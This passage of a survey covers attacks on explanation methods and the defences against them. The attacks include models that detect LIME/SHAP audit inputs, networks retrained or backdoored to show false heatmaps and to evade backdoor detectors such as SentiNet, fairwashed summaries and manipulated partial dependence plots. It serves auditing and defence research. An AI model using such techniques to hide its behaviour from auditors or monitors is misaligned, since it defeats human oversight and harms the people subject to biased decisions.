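gLIME was no better than LIME on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 100 features. Many of these are shares of the same population that must add up to 100%. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that the generators missed such strict relationships while the attacker's detector learned them. This kind of defence is therefore weakest when features depend closely on one another, which is also when ordinary sampling produces the most unrealistic inputs.

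They also tried more cautious attackers, who used the biased rule only when the detector was very sure an input was real. These attackers hid their use of race more often, but the improved methods still exposed it often enough to alert a regulator. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that even a few exposed cases would be enough to alert one. This is reasonable if the model should never use race and the auditor checks many people's explanations.

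Better sampling also changes the explanations of models that aren't designed to fool the explainer, negligibly for gSHAP but considerably for gLIME. A method that resists this attack isn't necessarily more faithful on those models. The auditor also needs data to train the generator, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposed another approach, Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares each person with similar people by giving more weight to reference records close to the one being explained. Mixing two similar records usually produces a plausible third one, and detectors trained to recognise the mixtures did much worse with narrow neighbourhoods. That is useful evidence that the method can resist an informed attacker, but the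 test of the whole attack covered only 10 COMPAS defendants. For them, the decoy had no effect on the explanation, and race got a larger share of the credit than under ordinary SHAP.

The narrower comparison also changes what the explanation measures. Using data on daily bicycle rentals, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction for a very warm day. SHAP gave the temperature a positive contribution because people cycle more on warm days than on cold ones, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative contribution because, among similarly hot days, rentals fell slightly as the temperature rose.

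In an audit, a narrow neighbourhood can also make discrimination look small. If a model uses only race, the score for race is roughly the share of the weight that falls on people of another race. That share might be 0.5 across the whole population but 0.05 among close neighbours, if most of them are the same race. Race would still rank first, but an auditor who looks at the size of the score could dismiss race as a minor factor.

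Experts can also write rules that the test points must obey, for instance that nobody aged 20 has 15 years of work experience. CLIME, a version of LIME, uses such rules. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, CLIME reduces the effect of Slack and colleagues' attack, but its rules must be written by hand and it works only on data with discrete values. They mention no test against a detector trained on the constrained test points.

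Baniecki and Biecek include knockoffs among the defences. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, made so that swapping any group of features for their copies leaves the overall distribution of records unchanged. If SHAP fills in missing features with perfect knockoffs, a record that mixes real and filled-in values has the same distribution as a real one. A detector that sees only a single record could then do no better than guessing, even if the attacker knew about the defence.

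Perfect knockoffs require knowing the full distribution of the features, which in practice has to be estimated. Like other substitutes that fit the data, they also have the drawback that two features that always agree both score zero.

Even if every test point looks realistic, a company could recognise an audit from the pattern of queries, because LIME and SHAP send the model many variants of one person's record. Auditors could spread the queries out and mix them with ordinary traffic. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker doesn't know when an audit is taking place.

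### Looking for the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer try to catch the model changing its behaviour. Their method compares the decision at each test point with the model's decisions on the nearest real records. It calculates

score = d_other / (d_same + d_other),

where d_same is the typical distance to nearby records with the same decision, and d_other is the distance to those with a different decision. If the distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75 and the decision fits its surroundings. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25 and the decision looks out of place. The auditor needs a set of real records but only the model's final decisions, with no access to its internal workings.

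To test a whole model, the auditor compares the scores of real records with those of the explainer's test points. A large gap suggests that the model follows a different rule on the test points. The table gives the range of gaps across the three datasets.

| Explainer | Gap without the attack | Gap with the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

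A threshold between the two columns catches every attack with no false alarms. But the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and they tested for false alarms on just one honest model per dataset. The columns are well separated for SHAP, but for LIME the honest COMPAS model had a gap of 0.11 and the dishonest Communities and Crime models had gaps of 0.12, which leaves almost no room for error on a new dataset. An honest model can also behave strangely on artificial inputs, as the housing regression did when it predicted a price of minus $1 million.

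The auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation, by discarding test points whose decisions look out of place and generating new ones until there are enough. On COMPAS with two decoys, a measure of how well LIME's ranking matched the features the model used fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under the attack and returned to 0.31 after the repair.

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the check. Such an attacker could choose a harmless rule that agrees with the biased one on most test points and differs just enough to push race down the ranking, so fewer decisions would look out of place. This would make the deception less complete, but the experiments do not show by how much.

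### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They hoped to exploit how differently the two methods fail as detectors improve, since LIME works for longer but then fails abruptly, while SHAP weakens earlier but gradually. In their COMPAS experiments, SHLIME identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate declined gradually.

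The attacks in this test used detectors built for LIME or for SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one for SHLIME, and that this prevents a fair comparison with the original methods. An informed attacker could train a single detector on both kinds of test point.

Multiplication is also a poor way to combine the scores, because a zero from one method cancels the evidence from the other. In Slack and colleagues' example, LIME's coefficient for race fell to 0, so race would score 0 in SHLIME however large its SHAP value. Two negative scores would produce a positive one, and SHAP values can be negative, although the paper says they lie between 0 and 1. An auditor would learn more by keeping the two explanations separate and investigating any large disagreement, especially since the models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP.

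### Explaining recorded decisions

The switch becomes useless if the explainer never sends the model an artificial input. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, base their explanations entirely on decisions the model has already made about real cases. They fit a single formula to all of them:

decision ≈ F(G + sum of sⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features).

G is the starting estimate when nothing is known about the case, and F turns the total into a probability. The score for feature j, sⱼ(xⱼ), measures how much knowing that feature should change the prediction of the model's decision. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so the formula has to make reasonable predictions from any subset of them.

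Rawal and colleagues repeated Slack and colleagues' attacks on the same three datasets. The table shows how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first. Each Rule of Thumb column covers the same models as the column to its left.

| Dataset and decoys | LIME | Rule of Thumb | SHAP | Rule of Thumb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit, one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, one | 0% | 100% | 1.9% | 100% |
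| COMPAS, two | 0.3% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0% | 89.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0% | 91% | 1% | 90% |

Some of the SHAP results differ from the original ones. With two decoys on Communities and Crime, for example, SHAP ranked race first in 1% of cases in this study, compared with 29% in the original. The attack's success rate evidently depends on details of the set-up, but it usually worked in both studies.

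Rule of Thumb's design nearly guarantees its result. The attackers built these models to fool LIME or SHAP, and the models behave differently only on inputs that Rule of Thumb never uses. An attacker who knew about Rule of Thumb would gain nothing from changing the model's behaviour on those inputs. To change the explanation, they would have to change decisions about real people or find a weakness in Rule of Thumb's formula.

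One such weakness is that the formula adds up separate scores, so it can miss features that matter only in combination, like the two coins discussed earlier. If a lender approved only women in the north and only men in the south, with equal numbers in all four groups, gender and region would both score zero. The experiments included no such model. The formula also gives everyone with the same value of a feature the same score for it, so it can't show that a model treats debt differently for different applicants.

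Like conditional Shapley values, Rule of Thumb can give a high score to a feature the model never uses if that feature predicts the model's decisions. This probably contributed to the lower figures for Communities and Crime, where many features are closely related to a community's racial make-up. Rawal and colleagues also used the method to test whether a language model's selection of CVs was related to the candidates' race, gender and politics, none of which the model had received. They found that all three had negligible importance.

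Rule of Thumb also works when the auditor can't run the model at all. Rawal and colleagues revisited an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation that had collected listings from the website. To apply SHAP, they first had to train stand-in models on those listings. Five stand-ins had similar accuracy, from 69% to 72%, and SHAP ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important feature for all five, but the next most important feature varied. Rule of Thumb needed no stand-in, and the second most important feature it found was often whether Amazon was the seller. This shows that Amazon being the seller is associated with a product's ranking, but doesn't prove that Amazon's software promotes those products because Amazon sells them.

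An attacker who can't exploit the formula could still interfere with the records. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to the datasets behind high-risk systems but normally doesn't let them run the systems on new inputs. Rule of Thumb suits that arrangement well, but a company that chooses which decisions to disclose can leave out the ones that would expose it.

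## Networks retrained or backdoored to show false explanations

The attack on LIME and SHAP works because those methods run the model on artificial inputs, which the model can be built to detect. Gradient explanations don't use such inputs, but whoever trains a neural network can still adjust its weights until these explanations are false for every input, with little loss of accuracy.

### Training a network towards a false heatmap

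Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them a little further to minimise

classification error + λ × distance from the false explanation,

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. In one version, the false explanation was a highlighted frame around the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed. The researchers attacked Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) separately. The table shows each network's accuracy, and the share of 10,000 new images for which the heatmap moved to the frame.

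| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy after Grad-CAM attack | Grad-CAM heatmaps moved | Accuracy after LRP attack | LRP heatmaps moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89% | 71.8% | 88% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97% | 73.0% | 83% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 82% | 72.5% | 27% |

A heatmap counted as moved if its average squared distance from the frame was at most 0.2, a threshold the researchers chose themselves.

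They also tried to swap the explanations of two classes, so that the heatmap for "African elephant" would highlight a fire engine in the same picture. The LRP attack succeeded for about 95% of 200 composite pictures on VGG19. On ResNet50, the Grad-CAM attack worked better, succeeding for 76% of the elephant explanations and 88% of the fire-engine ones. Neither attack succeeded more than 4% of the time on DenseNet121.

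Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed what a network relied on, because the new heatmaps would then be correct. They used a DenseNet121 that they had trained to hide its most important pixels from Grad-CAM. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by each heatmap and measured how quickly the network's score fell. The original heatmap's order lowered the retrained network's score about as quickly as the original network's, so both networks relied on similar regions. The new heatmap's order lowered the score more slowly than a random order did.

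An experiment by Heo and colleagues suggests that a regulator could detect hidden bias without the original model or the training data, although they argue the opposite. The comparison with a random order needs only the retrained network and some images, and a heatmap that does worse than chance is a clear warning. Comparing two explanation methods can also help. On ResNet50, the attack on Grad-CAM moved 97% of Grad-CAM heatmaps but fewer than 1% of LRP heatmaps.

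### What accuracy leaves undetermined

The same kind of training can hide a sensitive feature from explanations of models that use tabular data. Baniecki and Biecek list experiments by Dimanov and colleagues on credit, COMPAS and income data, with explanation methods that included gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. The altered networks made nearly the same predictions as before, but features such as sex and race received low importance scores.

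A simple formula shows how a gradient can miss a feature completely. Suppose a model's output equals g, where g is 0 for women and 1 for men. Its gradient is 1. Replace the formula with

3g² − 2g³

and the output is still 0 for women and 1 for men, but the gradient, 6g(1 − g), is zero for both. The decisions still depend entirely on gender. Integrated gradients would expose this, since the path from g = 0 to g = 1 still gives a score of 1. A model can lower that score too if it takes the same information from correlated features. The low score would then be right about the gender field, but the decisions could be just as unequal.

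Anders and colleagues found a more general reason why accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and the researchers picture that part as a surface. Accuracy on real data determines how the output changes when an input moves along this surface, but not when the input moves off it.

The two sensors discussed earlier, which always agree, are a simple case. Adding c(x₁ − x₂) to a model that returns x₁ doesn't change its predictions on real data, but it changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1 + c, −c). Only the sum of the two components stays at 1, because it measures how the output changes when both readings rise by the same amount, and in real data the readings always change together.

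Images give an attacker far more freedom to change the explanation. A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. If real photographs varied in only 30 independent directions around that point, the data would not constrain the gradient in the other 3,042. According to Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Anders and colleagues proved that a model with the same behaviour and a different explanation always exists. An attacker has less room when features vary independently, because the data then determine more of the gradient.

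Their defence keeps only the part of the explanation that lies along the surface. For the sensors, this gives (½, ½) whatever the value of c. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that the correction depends only on the data, so altering the model cannot defeat it. However, the defender must estimate the surface from data the attacker has not altered. The corrected explanation also gives x₂ half the credit even if the model never uses it, as conditional Shapley values do.

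### Backdoors with three different aims

A network whose explanations always highlight the edge of the picture will soon look suspicious. A backdoor avoids this by producing the false explanation only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Adding a trigger also takes almost no time, whereas Noppel needed about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card to alter ten images so that their explanations came out false.

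Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, retrained a network on a mixture of ordinary images and images with a trigger. As in Heo's attack, the training combined classification error with distance from a target explanation, but the target depended on whether the trigger was present. They distinguished three aims:

- **Change only the explanation.** A picture keeps its correct label, but the heatmap shows a square that has nothing to do with the object.
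- **Change both.** The network labels a malicious phone app as safe, and the explanation lists harmless features to distract the analyst.
- **Change only the prediction.** The network labels a dog as a car, while the heatmap still highlights the dog's head and ignores the trigger.

They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of traffic signs, where a trigger could be a sticker on a real sign. The CIFAR-10 network was originally 91.9% accurate, and the trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. For the second aim, the target explanation was a fixed random pattern. The table gives Noppel's later figures for these attacks.

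| Aim | Explanation method | Accuracy without trigger | Result with trigger | Distance from target explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation only | Gradient | 91.7% | 81.6% correct | 0.12 |
| Explanation only | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 89.3% correct | 0.04 |
| Both | Gradient | 91.7% | 100% labelled "automobile" | 0.09 |
| Both | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 100% labelled "automobile" | 0.00 |
| Prediction only | Gradient | 91.6% | 100% labelled "automobile" | 0.61 |
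| Prediction only | Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 99.9% labelled "automobile" | 0.11 |

The distances are average squared differences. For comparison, when the attack targeted only Grad-CAM, the gradient explanation was 2.3 away from the target. Preserving a normal gradient explanation was the hardest task, probably because such explanations differ from image to image and consist of scattered points. Testing these networks only on ordinary images would have shown almost no loss of accuracy.

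The malware experiment used DREBIN, a collection of features from about 130,000 Android apps. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The altered network classified every malicious app with the trigger as safe. The ten features ranked highest in the explanations were almost always the ten the attacker had chosen, all of which are common in safe apps.

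This backdoor was easier to notice than the ones for images. On apps without the trigger, the altered network caught 81% of malicious apps, up from 70%, but only 57% of its alarms were correct, down from 66%. It therefore raised about a third more alarms on these apps than the original network did, although Noppel describes it as favouring "safe" classifications.

### When the explanation is itself the security check

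The third aim matters most where software uses explanations to look for backdoors. With an ordinary backdoor, the heatmap tends to highlight the trigger. SentiNet, a detection system, cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto clean images to see whether their labels change. Februus removes the region and fills the gap with generated content.

Neither SentiNet nor Februus worked against backdoors that kept the heatmap normal. In Noppel's tests, SentiNet's measurements separated triggered images from clean ones at least 99% of the time for ordinary backdoors, but at most 65% of the time for the disguised ones, where guessing would score 50%. Februus cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6%, but the rate for disguised backdoors stayed above 99%.

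These systems fail because they look for the trigger in the region the explanation highlights. A defender could instead cover different parts of an image in turn and check whether the label suddenly changes. This test doesn't depend on the heatmap.

### Advice that depends on a hidden nudge

Slack and colleagues used similar training for the attack on counterfactual explanations described earlier, in which a small secret change to the favoured group's records gives that group advice that is much easier to follow.

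The attack works because the search moves in whichever direction improves the result, so it can settle on a distant solution and miss a nearer one. Suppose an applicant is at 0 on some scale, and the model approves anyone at −10 or below and anyone at 1 or above. If the model's score is lowest at 0.1 and rises in both directions, a search that starts at 0 moves left and recommends a change of 10. Adding 0.2 to the starting point makes the search move right and find approval at 1.

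To create such a landscape, Slack and colleagues trained the network and the secret change together, keeping the change small and the predictions accurate.

An auditor could look for the secret change by starting the search from several slightly different points, or by using a method that doesn't follow the slope. In one of the four tests, an auditor comparing the groups would have had questions even before anyone added the change. With a search method called DiCE, the average distance was then 49.6 for the disadvantaged group and 42.6 for the favoured group.

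Baniecki and Biecek pair this attack with two defences that look for more robust counterfactuals. One favours recommendations that still lead to approval if the person slightly misses the target. This helps applicants but doesn't solve the problem, because both the distant counterfactual and the near one could pass that test.

### Forging an explanation by accident

Developers also train networks to produce chosen explanations for good reasons. If an animal classifier relies on the background, they may penalise it whenever the heatmap highlights anything except the animal. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this closely resembles an attack. The training objective has the same two parts as Heo's, and only the intention differs.

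A network can satisfy such an objective by no longer using the background, which is what the developer wants, or by using it in a way that the explanation method doesn't detect. The second can easily happen, as with the gender formula above. If b is 0 for grass and 1 for sand, a model that computes 3b² − 2b³ relies only on the background, yet a penalty on its gradient at real images would be zero.

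Noppel and Wressnegger raise this as a risk but do not measure how often it happens. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the comparison of such training methods discussed earlier, gives some reason for concern, since two of the objectives improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. If a model was trained to produce certain heatmaps, those heatmaps aren't evidence that the training worked. Developers need a separate test, such as placing the same animals on different backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change.

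### Defences, and what has changed since 2024

Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed either backdoors in explanations or poisoned training data. Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no method designed to remove such manipulations from a network. Some general defences exist, but they have weaknesses against an attacker who controls the training.

Using several explanation methods helps the defender if the attacker prepared for only one. But Noppel trained a network to fool three at once: the gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which combines ideas from Grad-CAM and LRP. When the aim was to change both the prediction and the explanation, all three explanations came within 0.05 of the target. An attacker still has to guess which methods the defender will use.

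SmoothGrad offers some resistance to attacks trained on the plain gradient, but attackers can train against SmoothGrad too. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 to fool the plain gradient, they had to give up about 10 percentage points of top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses) before SmoothGrad showed a convincing false heatmap. When Noppel included SmoothGrad in the training of a backdoor, the false explanation came within 0.01 of its target, and accuracy on clean images was about 90%. Adding noise to the inputs to disrupt the trigger didn't help either, because accuracy on clean images began to fall at a tenth of the noise level that weakened the attack.

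Certificates, such as the one by Wicker and colleagues mentioned earlier, can bound how much an explanation changes when the weights change slightly. They help an owner who knows the original weights, but a buyer who receives a network already manipulated to show false explanations has no trustworthy original to compare it with.

The first defence aimed specifically at these backdoors came from Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using averages stored during training:

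output = γ × (signal − stored mean) / √(stored variance + ε) + β.

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The defence replaces these layers after the buyer receives the network, discarding the averages that the attacker's training produced. Noppel notes that this changes the network's architecture, and that it is not yet known whether the defence works against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could include the replacement layers in the training, as Noppel did with SmoothGrad.

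Attacks have also advanced. Noppel and Wressnegger had left open how much poisoned training data could alter explanations. Noppel describes joint work, also from 2024, that manipulated LIME explanations through poisoned data alone. The attack relies on LIME explaining a model's score while users usually see only the decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score above 0.5, and its model gives men 0.99 and women 0.01. If LIME weights its samples equally, it gives gender a coefficient of 0.98 and an unrelated decoy feature 0. If the model instead gives men 0.99 with the decoy and 0.51 without it, and women 0.49 with it and 0.01 without it, every decision stays the same, but the coefficients become 0.50 for gender and 0.48 for the decoy.

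Noppel's 2026 dissertation also presents a defence that trains networks on inputs altered to produce false explanations. Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training was already enough to make Grad-CAM explanations robust to such inputs. Adversarial training doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, however, since Heo and colleagues manipulated the Grad-CAM heatmaps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 by changing its weights.

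Research on cleaning and detecting manipulated networks has progressed less. Fine-pruning, a standard treatment for ordinary backdoors, alternates between retraining a network on clean data and removing some of its units. In their survey, Noppel and Wressnegger expected it to remove explanation backdoors as well. By 2026, Noppel called this an open question, because the method relies on finding units that respond strongly to the trigger, and explanation backdoors may not have any. Fang and Choromanska tested fine-pruning and three other defences against their explanation backdoors, and not all of the defences worked. Noppel still knew of no in-depth study of how to detect a network whose weights had been altered to falsify its explanations.

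## Explanations supplied by the party being audited

A company that explains its own model can control what the auditor sees without retraining the model or hiding a backdoor in it, because most models have many possible explanations and the company chooses which one to present.

The company may be able to hide discrimination without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan if they had belonged to that group, or that they would have got it with twice the income. Both statements can be true of the same model, but only the first would give the applicant grounds to complain.

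### Summaries that look fairer than the model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) coined the term and tested the idea on a common kind of global explanation, in which a company trains a simple model to imitate its complex one and shows the simple model to the auditor as a summary. The usual measure of a summary's quality is fidelity, the share of people for whom both models give the same decision. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference in how often two groups get a particular decision, such as a loan approval.

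A summary with high fidelity can still hide a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A summary that shows 10 of the approved men as refused and 10 of the refused women as approved reports 50 approvals in each group, yet it matches 180 of the 200 decisions, a fidelity of 90%. The gap is even easier to hide when one group is small. With 900 men, 100 women and the same approval rates, showing 20 of the refused women as approved closes the gap, and the fidelity is 98%.

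Aïvodji and colleagues trained random forests on COMPAS and on Adult Income, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They summarized each model with short lists of if-then rules, then chose the list with the highest fidelity among those less than half as unfair as the model.

| Dataset | Model's unfairness | Summary's unfairness | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
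| Adult Income (gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The COMPAS summary gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, which ought to make an auditor suspicious. The Adult Income summary is harder to dismiss. Closing that much of the gap requires changing fewer than 4% of the decisions, so much of the 9% disagreement may come from reducing a random forest to a few rules, which would cause errors in an honest summary too.

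The researchers then ran an auditing tool that ranks features by importance. Gender was the second most important feature in the Adult Income model and the least important in its summary. Both rankings were correct, but an auditor who ran the tool only on the summary would not have learned how much the model that made the decisions relied on gender.

Explanations for individuals gave even more freedom to hide unfairness, because each one had to agree with the model about only one person. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had placed in the lower income group and around whom its decisions were noticeably unfair. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and showed no unfairness among similar people.

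A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets, several types of model and four definitions of unfairness. Summaries that were less than half as unfair as the model still had fidelity above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on a bank's marketing records, 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on COMPAS. Summaries trained without a fairness target had only slightly higher fidelity.

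The misleading summaries also worked almost as well on people the company had not used to build them, so an auditor who tests a summary on fresh cases would miss most of the deception. Many still worked when the model changed, so a company could update its model and keep the old summary. In one example, a summary with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other types of model trained on the same data.

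Aïvodji and colleagues suggest instead searching for the least unfair summary that reaches a given fidelity. If a summary can reach 95% fidelity and still look fair, 95% fidelity is poor evidence that the model is fair. The search shows how far a company could have understated its model's unfairness, but not whether it did.

Anyone who has the model's decisions and knows each person's group can do a simpler check by comparing the groups' approval rates directly. In the lending example, they would see 60 approvals for men and 40 for women. Fairwashing is therefore most dangerous for people who see only the explanation. Popoola and Sheppard call it a structural risk of all after-the-fact explanations, not just an unusual attack. That seems right, since even an honest company has to choose a summary and may prefer the flattering one without meaning to deceive.

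### How many queries it takes to expose a lie

A customer who receives only one explanation from a company cannot expose it as a lie. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. For any one refusal, the bouncer can cite an innocent rule that would have given the same result. They prove that the same is true of any model that gives yes-or-no decisions.

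Two people who wear the same shoes but differ in skin colour can expose the bouncer if he lets in only one of them. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair. If a model's decisions depend on a forbidden feature, at least one such pair must exist, but an outsider may need many attempts to find it.

To estimate how many, they trained 30 neural networks on German Credit, the loan dataset from earlier sections. They took 50 applicants and replaced their sensitive features with those of other applicants in the group. If a share p of these swaps changes the decision, the number of random pairs needed is

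n = log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − p).

| Feature replaced | Share of decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 |

The paper gives 160 to 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9%.

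Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that these lies are hard to detect, which is true for a customer. Few people could submit hundreds of loan applications, and the company could block anyone who tried. For a regulator with direct access to the model, testing 1,704 pairs takes little work. The experiment also used ordinary networks that relied only lightly on the sensitive features. The first pair that differed in gender would expose a model that decided purely by gender.

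If the regulator finds no changed decision in 1,704 random pairs, it can be fairly confident that such changes affect fewer than about 0.27% of pairs, but they may still be common in some small group. The test also catches only direct use of a feature, so a model that ignores ethnicity but relies on postcode would pass.

### Choosing the reference rows

A company that supplies the reference data can influence SHAP scores without changing the model or the software. Suppose a sensitive feature scores −0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0 against four reference rows. SHAP reports their mean, −0.2. If the company supplies only the last two rows, the mean is −0.05, and the feature looks a quarter as important.

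An auditor could not tell from this result that anyone had cheated. The six possible pairs of rows have means from −0.35 to −0.05, and two rows drawn at random would give −0.05 one time in six. With 100 random rows and the same spread of scores, the mean would typically differ from −0.2 by about 0.016, and −0.05 would almost never occur by chance. But the auditor would notice a problem only if they knew the true mean was near −0.2, and they cannot learn that from 100 rows selected by the company.

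Laberge and colleagues tested this in a realistic audit. The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone in two groups and can see that one group does worse. The company replies that legitimate features explain the gap, which can be true. In one of the paper's examples, a job involves lifting heavy objects, and men and women differ on average in height and muscle mass. The two sides agree to use SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company shares only a sample of complete records, and it chooses which ones.

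The researchers ran 46 attacks with samples of 200 records per group. On COMPAS and the bank marketing data, the sensitive feature's score typically fell by about 90%. On Adult Income and Communities and Crime, it typically fell by about 50%, though the most successful attack on each also reached 90%. In one Adult Income example, gender moved from first to sixth among the features that counted against women.

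The auditor ran two statistical tests on the samples. One compared each sample's average output with the average for the whole group, and the other compared the full spread of outputs. On honest samples, the tests gave a false alarm no more than 5% of the time, as intended, but they consistently failed to detect the selected samples.

The tests missed the selection because they used only the model's outputs. Many different people get the same output, so a sample can have the right mix of outputs and still contain an unusual mix of people. Every record was also genuine, whereas an earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek altered the records, and the same tests consistently detected it. Comparing the other features with the full dataset might reveal a selected sample, but the privacy agreement prohibits that here.

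Selection cannot hide the gap between the groups, because the auditor already has everyone's outputs. The scores must add up to the gap in the sample, so shrinking the sensitive feature's share increases the share of the other features. If the gap is −0.3 and gender's share shrinks from −0.2 to −0.05, the share of the other features grows from −0.1 to −0.25. An auditor can then ask whether height and muscle mass could plausibly have that much effect. The attack is also limited in scope, since Laberge and colleagues developed it for marginal Shapley values and mainly for a single sensitive feature.

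### Partial dependence plots that hide a feature's effect

Insurers and their regulators often use partial dependence plots to examine a whole model. To plot the effect of age, the software sets every customer's age to 20, keeps their other details the same, runs the model and averages the predictions. It then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. The plot therefore depends on who the customers are and on how the model treats combinations of details that never occur, and an attacker can exploit either.

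In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) manipulated partial dependence plots by altering the data and leaving the model unchanged. For example, a model might give everyone a 30% risk of heart disease and add 40 percentage points for men with high blood pressure. If half the patients have high blood pressure, the plot shows a risk of 30% for women and 50% for men. If the auditor receives data in which only one patient in ten has high blood pressure, the figure for men drops to 34%.

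This works because the effect of sex depends on another feature. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, changing the other columns moves the whole plot up or down without altering its shape. More complex models give an attacker more opportunities. In the paper's tests, neural networks, support vector machines (another common type of classifier) and deep decision trees were the easiest to manipulate. Random forests were fairly resistant, while boosted trees became easier to manipulate as the number of trees grew.

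In the paper's main example, a developer wants to hide the role of sex in a model of heart disease. Altering three other columns made the plot almost flat, while a different alteration exaggerated the effect, which could cast suspicion on a model. The overall change in the data was small, at 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is an average over many columns, and one of them may have changed more. Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor never sees the original data. With even a modest random sample of it, the auditor could redraw the plot.

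Letting the auditor check the data does not help if the company has altered the model instead. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) used records of about 100,000 French motor-insurance policies to predict how many claims each driver would make. Age and driving experience had a correlation of 0.92, so the plot for age 20 included many drivers with decades of experience whose age the software had changed to 20.

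The altered model kept its original predictions for realistic records and gave different ones for unrealistic combinations, much like the models built to conceal their rule from LIME and SHAP. Suppose the average driver makes 0.12 claims a year and the model predicts 0.20 for real 20-year-olds. If half the records behind the plot are unrealistic and the model returns 0.04 for those, the plot averages the two predictions and shows 0.12 for 20-year-olds, as if age made no difference.

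The attack largely flattened the plots for age and vehicle value in the insurance data, and for age and race in COMPAS. It also worked without strong correlations between features. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of only 0.3, the attack left 92% of the model's predictions on realistic records unchanged. Yet the plot for an influential feature became nearly flat, and a feature with no real influence appeared to have a strong one.

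Xin and colleagues recommend plotting a line for each person as well as the average. On COMPAS, the full set of lines looked odd after the attack, but a plot of only the average and the 10th and 90th percentiles hid most of the problem. They also warn that a subtler attack might leave fewer visible signs.

In a 2026 article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker advise business leaders to examine the model's outputs for groups of real customers, such as age bands. This avoids impossible combinations, but it mixes the effect of age with the effect of experience, so higher predictions for young drivers don't prove that the model uses their age. But if the plot is flat and the predictions for real customers fall steeply with age, the insurer should have to explain the difference.

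### What the law asks for

Laws in Europe and the United States require explanations for some automated decisions, but they leave companies considerable freedom in how to produce them.

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems, which include those that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Under Article 13, a developer must make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

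Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision that significantly affects them, if the organisation used the output of certain high-risk systems to make it and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

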